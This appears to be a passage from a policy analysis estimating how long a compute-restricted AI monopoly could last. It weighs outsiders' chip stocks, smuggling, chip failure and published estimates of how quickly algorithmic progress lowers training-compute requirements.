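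Adding China to a US project would bring in about as many chips as adding all of America's allies. Neither step would help much alone, because each would leave about 2 million chips outside. If China and the allies both joined, the only chips left outside would be the 400,000 or so in unwilling countries and any that members' own citizens had hidden.

In the first three rows, outsiders who put every chip on one run would have 8 to 16 times the 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP extrapolated for the largest recent run. A tenth of their chips would roughly match that run. If the dangerous capability needs no more compute than that, limiting chips gives little or no holding time unless outsiders fail to cooperate. China could gather its chips far more easily than a dozen governments with competing interests could gather theirs, so the 2.2 million chips in the second row are probably more dangerous than the 2.0 million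 in the third.

The figure for hidden chips is the least certain in the table. A tenth of the smuggled chips would be anywhere from 29,000 to 160,000 over the 90% interval for smuggling. Owners who expected a regime to confiscate their chips might also hide some they had bought legally. If they hid 1% of the world's stock, the outsiders would have 200,000. How useful hidden chips are for training depends on how large a cluster can escape inspection.

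### Chips that fail and chips that arrive

By the end of 2026, the first three rows would probably be much larger. The US received 78% of new AI computing power in the first half of the year, according to *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that relays Epoch's customs data. If that share held all year, the other 22% of 33 million new H100-equivalents would add about 7 million to the 5.6 million already outside the US. The number of chips outside the US would more than double, even though the US share of the total would rise.

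Once a regime stopped new supplies, the outside stock would shrink as chips failed, but how quickly is uncertain. Epoch's researchers say that AI hardware generally lasts several years but that the exact lifetime is controversial, and their totals do not subtract retired chips. Commercial lifetimes would also be a poor guide, because cloud companies may replace working chips with newer ones that use less electricity. Outsiders who could not buy newer chips would keep the old ones running, and could also store spares or take parts from broken machines.

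Suppose 10% of the outsiders' chips fail each year, so that 59% still work after five years. The stock's growth factor is then 0.9, and with g = 3 the gap shrinks by a factor of 2.7 a year instead of 3. A hundredfold gap takes 4.6 years to close rather than 4.2. If 20% fail each year, it takes 5.3 years. At g = 10, even the higher failure rate adds less than three months, so waiting for chips to wear out would do little to prolong the monopoly if methods improve quickly.

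New chips are a bigger concern, but so few factories can make them that the regime has an advantage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies three bottlenecks: the silicon wafers that carry the processors, the packaging that joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked in layers. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the great majority of the most advanced wafers and also does the packaging. Outsiders could not quickly replace it, because additional manufacturing capacity takes years to build (CNAS, 2026).

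Taiwan's membership may matter more than its own stock of chips, because TSMC would be inside a regime of the US and its allies but outside one of only the US and China. In the second case, the count of 2 million chips in that row could grow quickly unless the two governments also controlled what TSMC produced and for whom.

If the US and its allies were inside the project, the main manufacturer outside it would be Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because of limited memory supply. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If Nvidia sells about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 4% of that would be 800,000 and 1% would be 200,000. At a 10% failure rate, 200,000 is roughly the number of chips that would fail in a stock of 2.2 million.

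If Nvidia's sales kept growing 2.5 times a year, even a constant 1% share of them would exceed a million H100-equivalents in 2028. Chinese memory makers also plan to expand, and the shortage should ease as 2030 approaches. Epoch estimates that Huawei's chips would still be three to four years behind Nvidia's by then, but outsiders can enlarge their stock without matching Nvidia.

The regime's own factories could supply outsiders with even more chips. Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers moved about 480,000 H100-equivalents to China in 2025, or 3.6% of that year's new supply. The same share of 2026's supply of 33 million would be 1.2 million, more than Huawei is likely to make. Nvidia has said that it will require some AI data centres outside the US to use a tracking tool, and the treaty that Barnett builds on would track every new chip from the factory. If tracking reduced the leak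 to 0.5%, about 165,000 H100-equivalents a year would still reach outsiders at 2026 production levels. Cutting production as well would reduce that number further, but would leave fewer chips for the sanctioned project and for everyone who uses AI.

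## Measuring how fast the compute requirement falls

The cleanest way to measure g, the efficiency rate, would be to train a model to the same level every year with the best methods available and record the compute used, but this would cost far too much at frontier scale. Researchers instead look for the release date, test scores and training compute of models that companies have already released. Few models have all three, because companies often keep the compute secret and most tests become too easy within a few years.

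The range of 3 to 60 that Barnett cites comes from two ways of using these records. Researchers can pick a score and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it, or they can fit an equation that relates capability to compute and date.

### Following the cheapest model

Aaron Scher, who produced the figure of 60 for MIRI, took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averaged ten widely used tests. For a given score, he started with the first model in the data to reach it, then added each later model that reached it with less compute than any earlier one. He fitted a straight line through these models, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in compute.

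For example, 22 models in his data scored at least 40. Six of them set the line between January and September 2025. Along that line, the compute needed fell about sixfold in under eight months. At that pace, it would fall 16.5-fold in a year, so g at this score is 16.5.

Scher repeated this for twelve scores. In the median line, the compute requirement fell by a factor of 16 a year. He also averaged the slopes, using weights he chose himself, and got a factor of 57, which he rounds to 60. The requirement halves every 2.9 months at the median rate and every two months at the rate of 60. His own forecast, which also took earlier research into account, was a fall by a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

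As a check, he compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training, one eleventh as much. At that pace, the compute requirement would fall 47-fold in a year.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried the same method with a different measure of capability. Across their lines, the compute requirement fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of 10. They put these results in an appendix because they considered the method less reliable than an equation.

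### Steep lines and wasteful models

The worst case in Scher's data is the line for a score of 45, which falls 30,000-fold a year. It starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 and had used far less compute by Epoch's estimate. The gap arose because xAI had used a lot of compute for the score it got, not because anyone had invented a much better way to train models in that week. Ho and colleagues give a similar warning about Grok 4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

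If we leave out this one line and keep Scher's other weights, his headline average drops from 57 to about 25. The median of 16 hardly changes, which is a good reason to prefer it. But even the median depends on which compute estimates he accepts. It falls to 13 if he keeps only the firmest and rises to 70 if he includes them all.

In the comments on Scher's post, one critic argued that xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were driving the results, and that both companies had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without the two models and got 44 for the weighted average and 16 for the median. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought it a bad sign that removing what was effectively one model had moved the average so much. The critic also agreed with Scher that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up progress.

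Some bad starting points remain after dropping two models. GPT-4, which scored 21.5 on the index, is the first point on Scher's lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 because the data contain hardly any earlier, weaker models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already scored 8.3, but nobody had a compute estimate for it. If it needed less compute than GPT-4, as it probably did, the line for a score of 5 starts too high and falls too steeply. Scher gave the lowest scores less weight for this reason.

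The critic suggested measuring two rates, one for catching up with wasteful models and one for catching up with efficient ones. The distinction matters when we choose C, the compute that the dangerous capability needs today. If C comes from a wasteful model, outsiders may be able to match that model with much less compute almost at once, but they can make that saving only once. If C comes from an efficient model, it already includes the saving, and an estimator who then uses a rate measured on Grok's successors would count the saving again every year.

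### Fitting an equation

The usual baseline, a threefold fall each year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They compared how well about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard collections of text. Researchers already knew roughly how prediction errors fall as models get larger and are trained on more text. Ho and colleagues added time to this relationship by treating a year of better methods as equivalent to multiplying the model's size and the amount of text by fixed factors.

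They tried around 90 versions of the equation and chose one that was especially good at predicting models it had not been fitted to. That version produced a halving time of 8.4 months, which is the source of Carlsmith's figure of about eight months. It puts g at about 2.7, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 5.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study, but Epoch AI's interval for the same estimate with updated data is much wider, from 1.5 to 64.

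The baseline covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also train models extensively after that stage to follow instructions and reason through problems. Improvements in this later training also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so 2.7 is probably too low for models made since 2023.

Parker Whitfill points out a different problem in his *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The data do not show how good each developer's methods are, and developers may choose how much compute to use partly because of those methods. If the companies with the best methods also use the most compute, their models do well for both reasons, but a researcher who can see only the compute will attribute too much of the performance to it and estimate g too low. If the companies with the best methods use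 less compute, the estimate will be too high.

Anson Ho, a lead author of both the 2024 paper and the Rosetta Stone paper, calls this potentially quite a devastating rebuttal. He writes in an article for Epoch AI that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than his 2024 estimate. If we take that to mean a halving time nine times longer, a hundredfold gap would take about 42 years to close instead of 4.6. That seems far too slow for catch-up progress, since models trained with less compute have overtaken those trained with more within months. Drawing a line through the models that used the least compute avoids this bias, because it doesn't require estimating how much capability extra compute adds.

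### A worked example

The Rosetta Stone paper reduces the problem by comparing models that one developer trained in the same way. It first builds a measure of capability meant to remain useful for longer than any single test. It assigns each of 179 models a number for capability and each of 38 tests a number for difficulty, then adjusts these numbers to match 1,324 known scores as closely as possible. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should get about 50% on it. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

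They then used the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute when methods stay the same, and b represents the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Meta trained models of several sizes in each generation with the same methods and data, so differences within a generation should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168, which means ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

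With k fixed at 0.168, subtracting k × ln(training compute) from a model's capability leaves b. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match that gain through compute alone, a developer would have to raise ln(training compute) by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, which means multiplying compute by e¹·⁷⁷, or about 6. Better methods therefore cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a sixth each year.

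Because the calculation divides by k inside an exponent, a small change in k has a large effect on the result. LLaMA 2 has a k of 0.20, which means the compute requirement falls by a factor of 4 a year, while LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives a factor of 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates from the three LLaMA generations range from 1 (no fall) to 50. Ho and colleagues do not know why extra compute seems to have helped LLaMA 3.1 less. They trust its figure less than the others, but had no strong reason to leave it out.

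The paper also reports other estimates. When k is estimated from all models with known compute, the compute requirement falls by a factor of only 2.7 a year. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the estimate attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. A regression that estimates the effects of compute and time together gives a factor of 20 a year, with a 95% interval from 7 to 40. It also cannot easily separate compute from methods, because the two improved together. The choice between these two analyses alone changes the time to close a hundredfold gap from 4.6 years to 1.5.

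Scher objects that the main result depends on just twelve LLaMA models. He thinks it odd to prefer that result to the lines through the lowest-compute models on the grounds that the lines have too little data. He has a point that twelve models is a small sample, but they at least provide a controlled comparison, and in Scher's own data an unlucky starting model can change a line's result a thousandfold.

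### Progress that everyone shares

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, deal with Whitfill's problem by including the developer in their regression. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The regression separates the effects of compute, release period and developer from what is specific to each model.

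They found that progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. That is about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods. But their estimates show no further shared progress between the middle period and the last, so a yearly rate from these data depends heavily on which months it covers. It also depends on the skill tested, since the shared gain on a set of hard mathematics problems was 11-fold rather than 7.5-fold.

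The differences between developers were much larger. Microsoft got as much from one unit of compute as small developers got from about 60, while DeepSeek's advantage over small developers was only 2.3-fold. Even within one company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of these figures rely on rough outside estimates of the compute used for secret models, but the main patterns remained when Mertens and colleagues excluded those estimates.

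This helps explain why the cheapest-model method gives such high numbers. Mertens and colleagues also tracked the least compute used to reach a low score, 15% after correcting for guesses. Among major developers, it fell 50-fold between a Google model and a later Nvidia one. Only about half of the improvement in efficiency came from shared progress, and the rest came from the difference between the two companies. When they included smaller developers, the fall was nearly 8,000-fold. Averaged over the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of their data, compute fell about 6-fold a year among major developers and about 60-fold a year with smaller developers included.

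A line through the models that needed the least compute can fall steeply because methods are improving everywhere or because the data starts to include a more efficient company. The second kind of fall affects how long a monopoly lasts only if outsiders have that company's methods or can develop equivalents.

### Tests that flatter newer models

Developers can train models to do well on popular tests without making them as capable as the scores suggest. If newer models benefit more from this, the compute requirement will appear to fall faster than it does. Scher accepts this as an important limitation. His index may also favour newer models because it includes tasks that require software tools, which almost nobody trained models to use two years earlier.

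In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such training by comparing models' results on tests that AI companies had used in public announcements with their results on other tests. Estimated capability was 0.12 higher on the publicised tests, equal to two or three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, though with only 19 tests they could have missed a real effect. At a k of 0.168, a gap of 0.12 would still correspond to a factor of two in compute. Ho thinks targeted training should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast estimates, because some of the improvement seems to carry over to other tasks.

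Reasoning models cause a different problem because they write out long chains of working before they answer. A model trained with less compute can match one trained with more by doing more work each time someone uses it, so some of the compute has only moved from training to use. In Scher's Qwen comparison, the older model wrote about 8.5 million tokens, or pieces of words, to complete the index's tests, and the newer one wrote about 60 million. By his rough estimates, the newer model took one eleventh of the compute to train, but running the tests cost about eleven times as much.

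That doesn't explain the whole saving, because the two Qwen models also got similar scores before their developers trained them to reason, although on a different set of tests. Scher adds that running a model usually costs little compared with what an attacker could spend, and cites a study in which AI models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The critic replied that current models are still far from catastrophic abilities, and that running costs do matter for the hardest tasks they can do.

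The shift to reasoning may also have been a one-off gain. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as if they had been trained with roughly ten times the compute. One such jump would make the yearly rate on a two-year trend line about 3.2 times as high, so a measured 16-fold yearly fall in the compute requirement would be about 5-fold without it. Nobody knows whether outsiders would get another jump of that size.

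### The estimates side by side

The table converts each estimate into the time it would take to close a hundredfold gap, if outsiders' compute stayed constant.

| Estimate | Models covered | Fall per year | Range | Hundredfold gap closes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7 times | 1.8–5.3 (95% interval) | 4.6 years |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 2022–2025, no reasoning models | about 3.5 times | not given as a yearly rate | 3.7 years |
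| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main equation | 2023–2025 | 6 times | 1–50 (across LLaMA generations) | 2.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, cheapest models | 2023–2025 | 10 times | 2–400 (across lines) | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | recent models, all training | 10 times | 2–50 (80% interval) | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, median line | 2023–2025 | 16 times | 2–30,000 (across lines) | 1.7 years |
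| MIRI, Scher's forecast | the year from late 2025 | 20 times | 2–200 (80% interval) | 1.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 2023–2025 | 57 times | 2–30,000 (across lines) | 1.1 years |

These estimates are not independent, because several use the same database of training compute and Ho had seen most of the others when he made his best guess. He says his guess might change from one day to the next.

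Ho still thinks the evidence shows the compute requirement falling severalfold each year, because different methods agree on at least that much. He gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but does substantially better on a general knowledge test. Epoch AI estimates that the requirement fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year between the two releases, based on how scores rose with compute in other GPT models.

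A more recent paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), uses a lower rate of about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. This figure pools four estimates, but the main one measures the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. That estimate is based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and is about 3.2 times a year after adjusting for better hardware. Training compute can fall faster than running compute if developers make models smaller and let them reason for longer, as the Qwen example shows. Scher regards the slower fall in running costs as modest evidence against his highest figures.

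For catch-up progress since 2023, a factor of ten a year is a reasonable central value. It allows for the later stages of training that the 2024 baseline leaves out, without relying on the few very steep lines behind the figure of 60. The uncertainty matters more than the central value, because over Ho's interval of 2 to 50, a hundredfold gap could close in as little as 14 months or last more than six and a half years. Some of the measured savings may not carry over to outsiders at all. Distillation, for example, requires a stronger model to copy, and some methods save more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) credits these scale-dependent methods with much of the historical gain.

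### A forecast with a date

Scher also made a testable prediction. On 29 September 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the index after about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. He predicted that within a year, the lowest training compute for a model scoring at least 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴.

The critic declined to bet but offered a rival forecast of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. Under that forecast, the compute requirement would fall about 13-fold in a year, compared with 20-fold under Scher's. Although the two disagreed about methods, their central forecasts differed by only about three months in the time needed to close a hundredfold gap. The critic added, however, that index scores would probably exaggerate real catch-up progress.

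The date has passed, but neither of them seems to have published a result. The forecasts have also become harder to judge because Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index after 2025, and the top models then scored only around 50 on version 4.0. On that version, the cheap model they predicted would have had to beat the best models in the world, which neither of them meant to predict.

Someone could still settle the question by running the 2025 version's tests on efficient models released before the deadline. They could also find DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on the new version and look for the model that matches it with the least compute. The two checks might give different answers because the new version contains different tests. Both would need reliable compute figures for small models.

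Even a clear result would test Scher's forecast less than the critic's. Scher's interval allows for a fall by any factor from 2 to 200, so only an unusual year would prove him wrong. The critic's interval runs only from about 4 to 63. If the qualifying model that used the least compute had needed 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fall by a factor of about 3, the result would have been outside the critic's interval and suggested that the old baseline was still a fair guide.

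## Whether outsiders would progress at the measured rate

Researchers measured the efficiency rate, g, during a period of open competition, when companies enlarged their training runs every year, published many of their methods and sold access to their best models. Outsiders under a monopoly would have a limited stock of chips and might have no leader to learn from. The central value of ten for catch-up progress therefore applies to them only to the extent that the causes of that progress would persist.

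### Methods that save more at larger scale

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT examined one of these causes in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Most earlier estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. The MIT team looked for *scale-dependent improvements*, which save a larger proportion as compute increases.

In their main experiment, they trained small versions of two language model designs and measured how well they predicted text. The LSTM, a leading design before 2017, reads a text in order and keeps a running summary. The Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, lets each word draw directly on the words before it. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer to predict text equally well. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, it needed 26 times as much, so the Transformer's advantage roughly quadrupled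 as compute increased about thirtyfold.

The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide their compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that favoured larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and text should grow together, a finding known as Chinchilla scaling. The two rules work about equally well near 10²⁰ FLOP, but at 2 × 10²³ FLOP the newer one reduces the compute needed almost tenfold.

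Other changes to the design mattered much less. When the team put four older components back into a modern Transformer, the model needed only 1.3 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the components' separate effects would have predicted 3.4 times. Combining the savings that individual papers report therefore exaggerates progress.

The total saving between 2017 and 2025 comes to 21,400-fold when extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The switch to Transformers contributes 846-fold and Chinchilla scaling almost tenfold, which together make up 91% of the total in logarithmic terms. For 2012 to 2023, the same method gives a saving of 2.23-fold a year at about 10²³ FLOP, not far below the 2.7 that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. But it suggests that much of what looked like a steady supply of new methods may have come from applying two old ones at ever larger scale.

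The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the result depends on the trend continuing for more than five further orders of magnitude. A sensitivity test in the revised paper starts from a lower total of 3,360-fold for 2012 to 2023. Changing the difference between the two designs' scaling trends by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or 1.8-fold to 2.6-fold a year over the eleven years. If the test did not also assume that the measured advantage at 10¹⁶ FLOP is correct, the range would widen to between 1.3-fold and 3.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite work by Droppo and Elibol that found the same pattern in speech models, which gives the basic finding some independent support.

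### What scale-dependence means for outsiders

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses these results to estimate what would have happened if training runs had stopped growing. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the saving from 2017 to 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. That lowers the yearly factor from about 3.5 to 1.9 and raises the time to close a hundredfold gap from 3.7 years to 7.3.

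Even this may be too fast, because most of the 155-fold saving came from the switch to Transformers, which outsiders have already made. Without that switch, the 21,400-fold total falls to about 25-fold over eight years, or 1.5-fold a year. Forethought thinks the paper undervalues mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. The paper credits them with a twofold saving, while other studies found savings of 7-fold and 20-fold. Those figures would raise the yearly factor to about 1.75 or 2.

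If new methods save proportionally more compute at larger scales, a developer with a small compute budget gains less from them than one with a large budget. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured the largest companies. But the gap to a fixed capability need not close more slowly for small outsiders. Suppose the capability needs 10²⁷ FLOP today, and a new method cuts that to 10²⁵ FLOP for anyone who has it. Outsiders with a budget of 10²⁴ FLOP would get less than a hundredfold saving on the models they can train now, but their gap to the capability would still shrink from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10.

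Scale-dependence hinders outsiders mainly by making good methods harder to recognise. A team that could run only experiments near 10²⁰ FLOP would have seen almost no difference between the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules. Small experiments can also make weak methods look promising. Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The sanctioned project would avoid these problems if it kept enlarging its training runs. Forethought points out that if nobody had yet invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM about a hundredfold. The project would probably find the most valuable methods first, and if one leaked, it could save outsiders years.

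None of this explains the fast rates measured since 2023. The least training compute needed to reach a given score has fallen over time, so growth in training runs can't explain the steep trend. Ho observes in his article for Epoch AI that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, may also depend on scale. A model has to succeed occasionally before there is anything to reward, and small models tend to stop improving earlier than large ones. Forethought thinks it probably does depend on scale but says no study has established this.

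### Compute for experiments

Outsiders also need compute to look for better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate how many FLOP its experiments took and how fast their hardware was.

Many of the innovations needed surprisingly little compute. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which one H100 at 40% utilisation could perform in 28 hours. A quarter of the innovations used a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some of these still required many chips. The experiments for ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's memory across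 a cluster, ran on hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed with limited compute. Capping operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

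Losing half the innovations could still lengthen the holding time considerably. If every innovation contributed the same proportional saving, g would fall to its square root, from 10 to about 3.2, and the time to close any gap would double. But the savings are very unequal, and the most valuable innovation on the list, the Transformer, would easily have fit under the hardware cap. Its original experiments ran on eight old chips with less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

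Barnett warns that published papers leave out failed experiments and often the larger tests that confirm a method works at scale, so developing these methods took more compute than the papers report. But researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully and look for ideas that take little compute to test. His analysis covers only pre-training.

The FLOP required for an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used more than a negligible amount. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation will need 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand H100s, which could do that much computation in a month. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. Outsiders with 2 million chips could run 2,000 such projects at once. Outsiders with only the 66,000 hidden chips assumed earlier could run 66, provided they could link a thousand chips together without inspectors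 noticing.

Chips would be a much tighter limit if research required experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, investigated this using the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution* between researchers and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above one, a firm can largely make up for scarce compute with more researchers, while if it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

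The basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and firms responded by using far more of it per employee, as they would if compute were a good substitute for employees. The other model was based on how many experiments near the size of the largest training run a firm could afford. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages because the largest runs kept growing. That model gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

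The evidence for either answer is thin, with only 27 yearly observations of four firms. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they used one report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every firm spent a third as much on research as on training every year. This nearly fixes the number of large experiments each firm could run, but the second model depends on variation in that number. The assumption also conflicts with Epoch AI's finding that most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments in 2024.

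A newer theoretical paper, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), allows for both possibilities. In its model, a shortage of human labour, compute for experiments or compute for training can limit how much AI speeds up research. The paper doesn't settle how severe each shortage would be.

Outsiders would have one advantage over a company because they could use all their chips for experiments. They would have no reason to reserve any for the final run until they had enough compute to build the dangerous capability. If a year of their compute were a hundredth of what the capability now requires, they could run ten experiments a year that each use a thousandth of that requirement. That may be enough to test many ideas, though not those whose benefits appear only at full scale.

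### Better data

Ho finds it hard to believe that better designs and training methods alone reduced the compute requirement tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model would be about a million times as efficient. Yet the two are fairly similar in design. He thinks better training data accounts for much of the difference.

He draws on an argument by Beren Millidge, which *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* reproduces. Millidge compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. He says that their designs are practically identical, but that Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Gundlach and colleagues could not have detected progress from better training data, because they measured how well models predict a fixed collection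 of text. Their rate of 2.23 may therefore leave out one of the main causes of recent gains.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold. Replacing the recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

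Replacing both together saved only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, compared with the 44-fold obtained by multiplying the separate savings. At that yearly rate, a hundredfold gap would take ten years to close. The rate is probably the closest available measurement of what a group with few chips and only public knowledge could achieve. But it leaves out synthetic data, private data and everything after pre-training, and Patel and Han expect some of the recipes to save more at larger scale.

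Filtering data may have the opposite pattern and help small developers most. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on samples of Common Crawl, a large web archive, with and without the usual filters. Filtered data worked better when compute was scarce, but large models that trained for long enough did better on the unfiltered pages. Some also improved when the researchers added documents with the words in random order. Mohri and colleagues predict that, for the whole archive, leaving the data unfiltered could beat a standard filter from about 10³⁰ FLOP. The largest budget calculated earlier for an outsider was 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so outsiders would still benefit from filtering.

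Outsiders could keep the text collections already published and continue to refine them, since small experiments are enough to compare filters. But most of the public collections in Patel and Han's experiment are filtered from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much anyone can gain by filtering it again.

New data costs more. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each have revenue of around $1 billion, and thinks most of it comes from large AI companies. These companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and commission copies of websites and computer programs for models to practise in. A large state could afford this, but a secret group would struggle to recruit so many experts without attracting attention.

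Models can write training data much more cheaply than people can, and outsiders could use their own models or any released before the regime began. But if the sanctioned project kept its newer models to itself, outsiders would lose the best source of such data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow a rapid acceleration of AI progress without stopping it. Outsiders with weaker models and fewer experts would probably run short of data sooner than today's leading companies.

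### When there is no leader to follow

If a better method saved the same proportion of compute everywhere, catch-up and frontier progress would proceed at the same rate. The rates differ when only followers can make a saving.

Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the clearest example. If the strongest existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, others can use distillation to match it with less compute. Ho points out that this doesn't let anyone use the same 10²⁵ FLOP to build a stronger model. Distillation therefore raises measured catch-up progress without raising frontier progress.

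Followers also learn from what a leader has shown to be possible. OpenAI's o1 showed that training a model to reason at length could greatly improve its results, and DeepSeek nearly matched o1 within months. Ho suspects that distillation helped. Even without distillation, DeepSeek knew that the approach worked and had published results to aim for. A developer with no leader to follow might have spent those months on an idea that failed.

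The choice of rate therefore depends on what outsiders can observe. If the project publishes its methods or lets the public use its models, the rate of catch-up progress is the better guide. If the project works in secret, outsiders may hear that it has the dangerous capability without learning how the project achieved it. They can then invest with more confidence, but they still have to find the method themselves, so the rate of frontier progress fits them better.

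If the halt comes early, before anyone has shown that the capability is attainable, outsiders might choose the wrong approach or find that no existing approach reaches it. The formula assumes that the requirement C is known and falls steadily, but in this case C is a guess. A frontier rate is the better choice, though even that could be too optimistic for outsiders.

Outsiders' rate of progress also depends on when the regime begins. If several companies reach the capability first, their former staff and published results will remain available afterwards. Making the project secret at that point would cut off access to its newer models, but would not erase what outsiders had already learned about the capability.

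### A range for each case

The earlier estimates for leading models, 2.7 a year for pre-training alone and 6 from the Rosetta Stone paper's main equation, are a reasonable starting point for frontier progress. Both come from a period when compute was growing, so outsiders with a fixed stock might do worse. The catch-up estimate of ten would also need reducing, because outsiders would lose many of the competitors whose methods they now share, but the reduction would be smaller if the project is open, since they could still copy the leader. For outsiders with only hidden chips, the figures of 1.5 to 2.2 from the experiments on scale and data are more relevant, with some allowance for progress after pre-training.

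The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence, and nobody has measured progress under such conditions. A "large state" means outsiders with around a million chips or more.

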